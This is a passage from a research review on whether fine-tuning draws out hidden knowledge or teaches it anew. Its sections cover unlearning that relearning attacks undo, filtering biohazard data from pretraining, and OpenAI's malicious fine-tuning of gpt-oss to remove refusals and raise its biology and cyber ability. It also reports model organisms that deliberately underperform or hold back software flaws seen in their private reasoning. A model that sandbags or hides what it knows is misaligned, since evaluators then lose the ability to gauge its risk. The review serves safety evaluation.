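Newer unlearning methods do better on the same test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the T and V split to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of its results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The last column shows how far accuracy on V recovered from 25%, the guessing rate, toward the original model's score.

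| Unlearning method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy on V after training on T | Above-chance accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

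MLP Breaking changes what the feed-forward layers produce on the unwanted text. CIR and MCU are refinements that steer the changes away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. These dominant directions are common to many texts. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly alters activations along them, and that fine-tuning on T often reversed more than 90% of that alteration. Their theory gives the share reversed as approximately

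1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, t is the amount of training and c is a constant. If training reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

A low figure on V can mean that the facts are gone, that more training would bring them back, or that the model no longer works properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some unlearned versions of the same Llama model seemed to resist retraining only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Versions that remained intact regained 27 to 30 percentage points. The best model in Xiao and colleagues' table kept nearly all its general knowledge, so collapse can't explain its result. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports similarly durable forgetting with another method, where training on some of the forgotten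 facts recovered little beyond those facts.

### Why harmless text brings knowledge back

Fine-tuning can restore hidden knowledge even when the training data is unrelated to it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used unlearning to reduce a Llama model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 71.0% to 3.0%. After fine-tuning on general web text, it scored 72.7%. The 3.0% score had already hinted that the knowledge was still there, since random guessing would have scored about 25%. The unlearned model mostly failed to give a valid answer, but 59% of its valid answers were correct. It was more like the railway model that declined every question than the one that lacked the dates.

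But unrelated text doesn't always restore the hidden knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored it, while irrelevant samples did not. Related biology samples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, so samples from one field can restore knowledge of another. The results may differ because the studies used different unlearning methods, models and training data.

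Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless data can restore knowledge, and the most intuitive is that the data shares a subject with the deleted knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which text on a related topic can strengthen the surviving knowledge more than the behaviour that suppresses it, even if the text contains none of the deleted material. The account covers knowledge a model acquired in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

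Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more than their topic in restoring forgotten knowledge. They made a model forget the names of invented authors, then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions about different authors' names. The questions about different authors' names, which shared the wording of the forgotten questions, consistently restored more of the forgotten names. They found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrases around each name, such as "The full name of the author is", more strongly than the name itself. When fine-tuning restored the phrase, the name came back with it. When they reworded the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names directly, and recovery largely stopped.

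This experiment separates topic from wording, but it doesn't separate wording from task, since both sets of name questions ask for the same kind of answer. The wider evidence is weaker. Yoon and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that had found topic to be decisive and showed that models had also been trained more on the more relevant datasets. With equal training, meaningless Latin filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about him did. But they measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which could rise because the model was writing normal sentences again, even if the facts in them were wrong.

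Xiao and colleagues' account, based on dominant directions, may fit either explanation, because a shared topic or a shared sentence pattern could involve those directions. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for the mechanism in two-layer networks small enough to interpret. Each network learned to recognise several logical rules, which the researchers could see in its weights. They erased one rule and then trained the network only on the others. The erased rule returned in 46% of runs with one erasure method and in 83% with another. The weights moved almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken, so the recovery was not due to random changes.

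Kodama and colleagues also trained a new network to copy the original on data that left out the unwanted rule. Its weights for that rule were almost nothing like the original's, and training on the other rules never brought the rule back. When trained on the missing rule itself, this network typically learned it in 17 passes through the data, compared with 7 and 10 for the networks in which the rule was only hidden. Teaching took only about twice as long as elicitation, which also suggests that speed alone is poor evidence of which one occurred. These are toy networks, however, and the ratio could be very different in a language model.

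### From hidden knowledge to real gains

Researchers build models with hidden abilities because they know of few natural cases in which a model performs below its ability. These artificial cases may be unusually easy to unlock, because a password-locked model has already been trained to do the task well and fine-tuning only has to remove a simple rule about when to do so. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that natural latent abilities may be less "salient", meaning less likely to appear when fine-tuning pushes the model towards better answers. Their design also tests only abilities that some prompt can bring out, but fine-tuning might bring out others that no prompt can.

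One experiment tested part of this concern with 18-million-parameter models that learned a number task from scratch. Some learned to hide the ability from the beginning. Unlocking it in them took two to four times as much data as in models that learned the task first and the hiding later, but still only a little. Because the models were so small, the experiment can't show how deeply a large model might hide an ability during pretraining.

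Hidden knowledge can also survive serious attempts to elicit it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report software flaws that a weaker reviewer could find and to withhold harder ones. The model still withheld these under repeated prompting, and it partly resisted fine-tuning. Many of the flaws missing from its answers appeared in its private reasoning. Finke and colleagues argue that success on easily unlocked models is weak evidence that a method would work on more resistant ones. An evaluator who fails to elicit an ability therefore can't assume it is absent.

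Easy recovery also does not prove that the capability was already present, because a model can learn something new from very little training, as the tic-tac-toe result shows. To tell whether fine-tuning elicited or taught a capability in a real model, an evaluator needs a test on which the two would give different results.

The T and V split could provide one for domain capability training, at least for facts. An evaluator would divide independent facts from the field into two sets, keep everything about V out of the training data, and start from a model with its refusals already removed. Suppose that model scores 40% on both sets before training, then 90% on T and 55% on V afterward. Suppose a control model without the facts gains 5 points on V from the same training, perhaps by learning the format. About 10 of the 15 points gained on V would then be latent knowledge. The further 35 points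 gained on T would depend on the answers being in the training data, so they would mostly count as teaching.

This would be harder with real training material than with birthdays. A textbook chapter on one fact often mentions others, and a model that can search the web during training might look up the answers in V. If the facts were hidden separately from one another, those in V might also stay hidden after training on T, which would make elicitation look smaller than it is. The split also doesn't work for skills, so an evaluator would need another way to judge whether the model had become better at using the facts.

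## Models that never saw the knowledge

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a topic before a model is first trained. It can provide a control that most unlearning experiments lack, a model that never learned the topic. If the filter works, fine-tuning can't reveal stored facts about the topic because the model has none. A second model, trained the same way but on unfiltered data, shows what the same fine-tuning does when the knowledge is present.

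Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI, for example, reduced the amount of biology in the data for gpt-oss. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance* that no developer has publicly described precisely what it filtered or how well the filtering worked. They trained models from scratch, with and without filtering, and released them.

### Filtering out one part of biology

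Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a final stage with more scientific papers and practice questions. To remove knowledge related to biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, then flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

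The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter also removed every flagged web page, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, though more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the proxy benchmark that Deeb and Roger also used. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other options. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

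| Model | Documents removed, web stage | Documents removed, final stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering did little or no harm to general ability, but how much of the target knowledge it appeared to remove depends on the test. When the models rated answers separately, the two filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they both kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have learned some answers from documents the filter missed, inferred some from general biology, or found more clues in the options. So a filtered model isn't quite like Model C in the railway example, which had none of the dates.

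The filter might also have removed practice with this kind of question. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at about 10. If the weakly filtered model had known the answers but mishandled the format, the gap should have narrowed.

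### Putting the topic back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, from the same collection that the benchmark drew on for its questions. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the number of pretraining tokens.

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, every model improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end. The paper plots these scores as curves without stating the final values. The filtered models were still behind when training ended at 10,000 steps, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance.

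The remaining gap doesn't show the limit of what a filtered model can learn. The experiments with Wikipedia articles and short books showed that models learn facts poorly by rereading raw documents, and O'Brien and colleagues tried only two passes. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to this kind of training, and doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data.

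The filtered models' improvement may also overstate how many facts they learned. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false versions of the papers to the final stage of pretraining, hoping to make the correct facts harder to teach. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Because these papers were meant to contain only wrong information, the researchers suspect that biology-related text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. The real papers could have had the same effect.

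For comparison, the researchers applied circuit-breaking to unfiltered models after pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, circuit-breaking did better than filtering on multiple choice and worse on separately rated answers. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the papers more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is more informative about whether the models already had the knowledge. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the text was unrelated to the removed subject, the circuit-broken models must have still had the knowledge. The filtered models' results are consistent with their lacking it, but in some of the unlearning experiments, harmless text failed to bring back knowledge that was present.

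### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about the subject filtered out of the training data, and tested the filtered models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models did well when they had the abstract, because they had learned from text on other subjects how to find the relevant statement in a passage and match it to a question.

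These questions required little skill, however, because the researchers designed them to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can look up an answer in an unfamiliar field, but it doesn't show that the model can combine several papers or work out why an experiment failed.

Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But fine-tuning the models and also supplying the abstract defeated all of the defences.

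O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on any particular fact and which earlier researchers had struggled to filter out. The *International AI Safety Report* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. If this explanation is right, filtering is a good way to make a control model for facts but not for skills such as troubleshooting, because nobody could remove every document that helps a model learn them.

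### Genome and protein models

Experiments on biological models seem to contradict these results. A genome model learns to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. The model quickly became good at predicting the sequences of close relatives of the viruses it had trained on. It improved much less on more distant relatives, and in one case not significantly.

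This resembles the split between T and V, except that related viruses have similar genomes. Quick success on close relatives is therefore compatible with fine-tuning having taught the model something new. The weaker results on distant relatives also suggest teaching, because if Evo 2 had latent knowledge of all these viruses, training on some of them should have improved its results on the distant ones too.

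Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in Evo 2 without fine-tuning it. They trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, on the model's internal activations to estimate the effects of mutations in viruses. The probes did about as well as an unfiltered protein model. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model may already have contained this knowledge.

I would expect some such signal in any good model of biology, filtered or not.

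A mutation that stops a protein from folding may do so for the same reason in a virus as in a bacterium. The probes also learned from measured examples, which account for part of their success. And the unfiltered model was a low bar for comparison, since its family does relatively poorly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a later article by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes Evo 2's predictive abilities as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised.

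In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models on text without medical content. Probes on these models could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as probes on a model trained on unfiltered text, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The probes were apparently detecting that a word was unfamiliar to the model, which doesn't require the model to contain much knowledge about it.

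Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. It then predicted unseen viral sequences better than it had before, and better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. On a more practical test it did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers claim only that fine-tuning can restore the filtered abilities "to some degree". Neither they nor Wei and colleagues had an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so neither team could measure what share of the lost ability came back.

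Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models worse on them in every test and had little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even at the largest size. After the same further training on laboratory measurements, a restored model and one trained on the full data from the start performed almost equally well.

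Training a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins closed part of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins, although the same training helped the unfiltered model more. General knowledge of proteins therefore accounts for some but not all of what a filtered model can do with viruses.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models on protein sequences and tested them partly on predicting more sequences. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on papers and tested them on exam questions, so the models had to learn facts from long documents and recall them in another form.

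Language models can also recover very quickly when tested on predicting text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until they predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data without fine-tuning. The table shows how much text the largest models needed.

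| How the researchers limited medical knowledge | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medical text during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The model in the first row caught up after training on about a short book's worth of text. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much without closing the gap on exam questions. A short book is too little text to teach a model medicine, but enough to teach it how medical papers are written, which helps it predict the next word.

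*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Roland and colleagues filtered out subjects such as virology and nuclear physics but kept other scientific papers in the data, so their models had already learned the style of scientific writing. Fine-tuning on about 0.5 million tokens from the removed subjects restored less of the missing knowledge as the models got larger. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so a direct test would vary only whether the filtered model had been pretrained on similar papers.

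The last row of the table shows why the amount of fine-tuning a model needs is a poor measure of whether it lacked the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi regularly interrupted that model's pretraining to make medical documents less probable. It then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the model that had simply gone without those documents. The extra suppression made medicine harder to learn, but that doesn't mean the weights contained less medical knowledge to begin with.

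Fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way, as O'Brien and colleagues did, separates teaching from elicitation better than fine-tuning only the filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only the filtered model, as did Maiwald and colleagues in their main test. That comparison shows an evaluator when an attacker has undone the filter, but it gives only the filtered model practice with the style of the test.

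Another possible explanation is that filters leave related material behind. Documents about other subjects often contain a sentence or two about the removed one, and models can apparently learn a lot from these fragments. Rathi and Radford found that when they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead removed medical words and phrases from all documents, it only matched an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

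Roland and colleagues also tested a larger omission, in which only half the training data had labels and the unlabelled half went through unfiltered. The resulting models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model does 85% of the way through its training. A model trained on imperfectly filtered data may therefore still have knowledge to elicit, so its developer can't treat the filter as proof that the knowledge is absent.

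Leftover data can't explain everything, though, because Maiwald and colleagues' strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and fine-tuning still restored the lost performance. The amount of fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the results either. Maiwald and colleagues used about seven times as much as O'Brien and colleagues, relative to pretraining, but Wei and colleagues saw rapid gains on close relatives with very little fine-tuning.

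### Larger models and other fields

Three studies from 2026 found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn specifics found only in documents on the subject.

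The results on fine-tuning are less consistent. The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the filter, as a share of pretraining, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's language models but rose in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed after document filtering hardly changed between 113 million and 1 billion parameters. A larger filtered model therefore isn't necessarily harder to teach, even if its initial gap is wider.

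All these models are smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public version of the benchmark, so its knowledge of the subject was modest. They tested one field with multiple-choice questions and didn't train the models to follow instructions or carry out long tasks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions about stronger models: whether they need more extensive filtering, and whether they can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data. A more capable model would normally learn more specialised facts, so a filter would have more to remove. It would also know more general science and reason better, so it might work out some of the missing facts itself.

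## Worst-case fine-tuning of released models

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues, who call this malicious fine-tuning, wanted to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Their results can partly separate the gains from elicitation and the gains from teaching, though they didn't set out to do this.

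### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the role of this attacker and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters, with the reinforcement learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers could match that software.

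The researchers removed the refusals from one version and did nothing else to it. They also removed refusals from the biology version, and trained it to browse the web and do biology tasks. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. Comparing the gpt-oss versions with one another is more useful for finding where the gains came from.

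METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made that comparison easier by asking OpenAI to show which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability. OpenAI then reported results for the version changed only to remove its refusals. METR's role was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

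### Biology: refusals, the web and added ability

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, but it didn't outscore the experts on all of them. The expert scores in the table come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and from Wallace and colleagues. A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile.

| Test | Expert scores | gpt-oss after biology training | Did the released model often refuse? |
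|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | about 20% | above the experts | yes, always |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two | no |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both | no |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 36.4% (strong expert) | below | no |

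On the long-form questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored higher than the experts. The model already had most of this ability before fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, every version of gpt-oss without refusals could put together relevant information for all the stages that the test covers. The three other open-weight models, whose refusals the researchers had bypassed with prompts alone, scored about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the railway example, gpt-oss would be Model A, which could have given most of the dates but refused.

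Removing refusals can't explain much of the gain on the other three tests, because their questions are harmless enough that the released model rarely refused them. OpenAI checked ProtocolQA and found no refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to refusal removal and the browsing tool. If that is true of each test separately, browsing accounts for most of the gain on these three tests.

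If Model C, which had none of the railway dates, could search the web, it might answer all hundred questions and still have no dates in its weights. A gain from browsing is neither elicitation nor teaching in the usual sense, and it doesn't measure what fine-tuning put into the model. It still belongs in a worst-case estimate, because an attacker with an internet connection would get the same benefit. For some tests, the researchers blocked websites that would have given away the answers, so the model couldn't just look up an answer key.

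Browsing can also take skill. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before the study, and the biology training gave it more practice. Some of the gain may therefore come from having the browser and some from using it better. Only the better use reflects a change in the weights, and it probably built on an ability the model already had.

Any improvement not explained by refusal removal or browsing is the best candidate for ability added by the biology tasks. Wallace and colleagues credit part of the improvement to greater biological capability but don't give a figure for it. An outside comparison suggests that it wasn't large. On four tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. That lead combines the effects of refusal removal, the biology tasks and any difference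 between the original models. The biology tasks could have added much more than 3 to 5 points only if gpt-oss had started out behind DeepSeek.

### Targeted training on lab protocols

The training on biology tasks fell short most clearly on the protocol tests. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It recommended training gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added exercises in which the model had to find errors that o3 had inserted into protocols. The fine-tuned model still scored below the median expert.

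On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model and the original gpt-oss both did significantly better than the three other open-weight models, so most of the fine-tuned model's lead must have come from OpenAI's ordinary training.

These results are evidence against the model having a lot of latent troubleshooting skill that a little practice would bring out, but they don't show that the skill can't be taught. Reinforcement learning works poorly when a model rarely succeeds, and it can reward only attempts that draw on what the model already knows or finds while browsing. The experiments on new facts worked best with large amounts of reworded text about the subject. Wallace and colleagues didn't try this, and they describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete.

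They tested whether more computation at answering time would help by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. This didn't raise the score on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. But voting can't select a correct answer that the model gives less often than a wrong one, so the model might still have produced rarer correct answers that training could reinforce.

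### Cybersecurity: little to reveal and little learned

Neither refusals nor browsing could have distorted the cybersecurity result much. The original gpt-oss never refused the tests. The fine-tuned version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The change in its score therefore measures the effect of the cybersecurity capability training fairly directly.

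On professional-level challenges held out of training, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes a long series of steps, every model scored 0% without help.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None of the additional methods gained more than four points. The stronger model's solutions made little difference, even when gpt-oss first reworded them in its own style, whereas in the mathematics experiment by Cai and colleagues, a teacher's solutions to about 60 problems were enough to extend what models could solve.

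Wallace and colleagues think the model was limited by general weakness at long tasks rather than by a lack of cybersecurity knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks before the study, so training on a few hundred security challenges was unlikely to correct these problems. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on examining the model's failures. A direct test would give the model specialised security knowledge in the prompt and check whether it still failed.

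OpenAI's scoring may also hide some elicitation, because it counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves a challenge in 20% of attempts has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so raising its success rate to 90% would barely change the score. Reinforcement learning often produces this kind of gain in reliability. The small improvement is therefore evidence that the model didn't learn to solve new challenges, but weaker evidence that it didn't become more reliable on challenges it could already solve.

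The researchers also estimated how far repeated attempts could take gpt-oss, by fitting this curve to its results:

share solved in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. A smaller α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With an α of 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. On this curve, the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI normally ran 16 attempts per challenge, so this estimate is probably a long extrapolation. If the estimate is roughly right, gpt-oss could already solve most of these challenges occasionally, and the training did little to make those successes common.

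Whether the rare successes are useful depends on the attacker. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can tolerate hundreds of failures, but Wallace and colleagues point out that someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system cannot.

### The halved biology data

The study also contains indirect evidence about whether gpt-oss lacked biological knowledge that an attacker could have added. Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not halved these datasets for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. The researchers removed refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two did about equally well.

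Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore get no quick gains from pretraining gpt-oss further on biology. But they list as a limitation that more pretraining, for example on the documents they had filtered out, could provide further gains.

These statements are compatible if they refer to different data. Halving a dataset may remove very little knowledge, because most facts appear in several documents. If each document has an even chance of being dropped, a fact that appears in one document will disappear half the time, but a fact that appears in five will disappear only about 3% of the time. Filtering is meant to remove every document about a subject, so it can take out facts that halving would leave in. The comparison with o4-mini tests the halving, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained gpt-oss on the filtered documents.

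The tests may also have been poor at detecting missing facts. OpenAI found that, without web access, gpt-oss correctly answered 16.8% of short factual questions about many subjects, while o4-mini answered 23.4%. So gpt-oss seems to know fewer obscure facts overall, yet it matched o4-mini in biology. Perhaps the biology tests depend more on reasoning than on rare facts. If so, they couldn't show much about what the filter removed.

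In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their data, and fine-tuning on papers about the missing subject improved the filtered ones. gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, so *Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence, although its models were far smaller. Its results suggest that the limitation Wallace and colleagues list is real.

### What the study doesn't separate

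Even with a precise score for each version of gpt-oss, there might be no single answer to how much each change contributed. In a hypothetical example, a model takes a test with and without refusals, and with and without a browser.

| | No browser | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | 30 | 45 |

If an evaluator removes the refusals first, the score rises by 30 points, and adding the browser raises it by another 15. If the evaluator adds the browser first, the score doesn't change, and removing the refusals then raises it by all 45. Such results are clearest when a report gives all four scores: with neither change, with each alone, and with both. Including domain training would make eight versions, and Wallace and colleagues report only some of them.

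No combination of these versions would show whether the biology tasks brought out knowledge the model already had or added new knowledge. To find out, the evaluator would need to hold independent facts out of training, as in the T and V split, and turn the browser off for both training and testing. If scores on both sets of facts rose only when the browser was turned back on, the gain would come from searching. OpenAI's study has held-out tests, but their questions mix facts with skills, so higher scores could come from existing knowledge, new knowledge, or searching.

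The study also leaves out a case where fine-tuning seems more likely to teach new capability. METR notes that it didn't cover organisations with more funding than the assumed attacker. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publish the weights. An attacker who started from that model could get much more new knowledge than a few million dollars would buy.

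### Later releases

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for releasing open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such tests reported before release, though the paper doesn't count Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026.

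Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other hazardous subjects. Removing the refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", and the modified models remained comparable to other open-weight models.

This differs from gpt-oss's jump on the long-form questions, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Removing refusals can only raise a score if the model was refusing questions in that test, and gpt-oss rarely refused questions in most of its biology tests either. Thinking Machines gives no scores for the modified models, so it's unclear how often the unmodified models had refused.

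Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the versions modified to remove safeguards as a way to estimate latent capability. These versions can reveal only capability that refusals were hiding. In the auditing experiment by Taylor and colleagues, for example, models that deliberately underperformed kept doing so after they stopped refusing. Thinking Machines also reports no training to improve capability in specific domains, so the Inkling tests don't address whether fine-tuning can teach new capability. The company suggests that much hazardous biological knowledge comes from particular documents and that a developer could withhold it from a model. If so, an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge, and a test that only removes refusals would not measure that risk.

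Many newer models may have few refusals left to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Refusals therefore did not lower the released model's score on those tasks.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 comparison of the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others as released. On a set of high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, Beam refused 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%. One other model refused 77.1%, and the remaining ten refused at most 35.9%. All 13 models answered at least 97% of the harmless biology requests. Refusals therefore greatly affect results on explicitly hazardous tests but hardly affect them on proxy benchmarks.

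Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on one of the proxy benchmarks, the second-highest rate of the 13, and answered 37.9% correctly. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored 39.8%, only 1.9 points higher. If an evaluator removed Beam's refusals and then measured a 10-point gain on this benchmark, something other than the refusals would have to explain most of the gain.

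Beam's results also suggest that some elicitation was still possible. On a multi-step biology design task with ten items, it passed 82.1% of its completed attempts but solved every item in at least one of three attempts. Fine-tuning could raise its pass rate to 100% without enabling it to solve any new item.

### How old the 2025 scores are

The gpt-oss results cover models and tests from 2025. Reflection used newer versions of SecureBio's tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% without tools or fine-tuning, compared with an expert reference of 31%. These models included gpt-oss as released, so it doesn't need adversarial fine-tuning to outscore the experts on this test.

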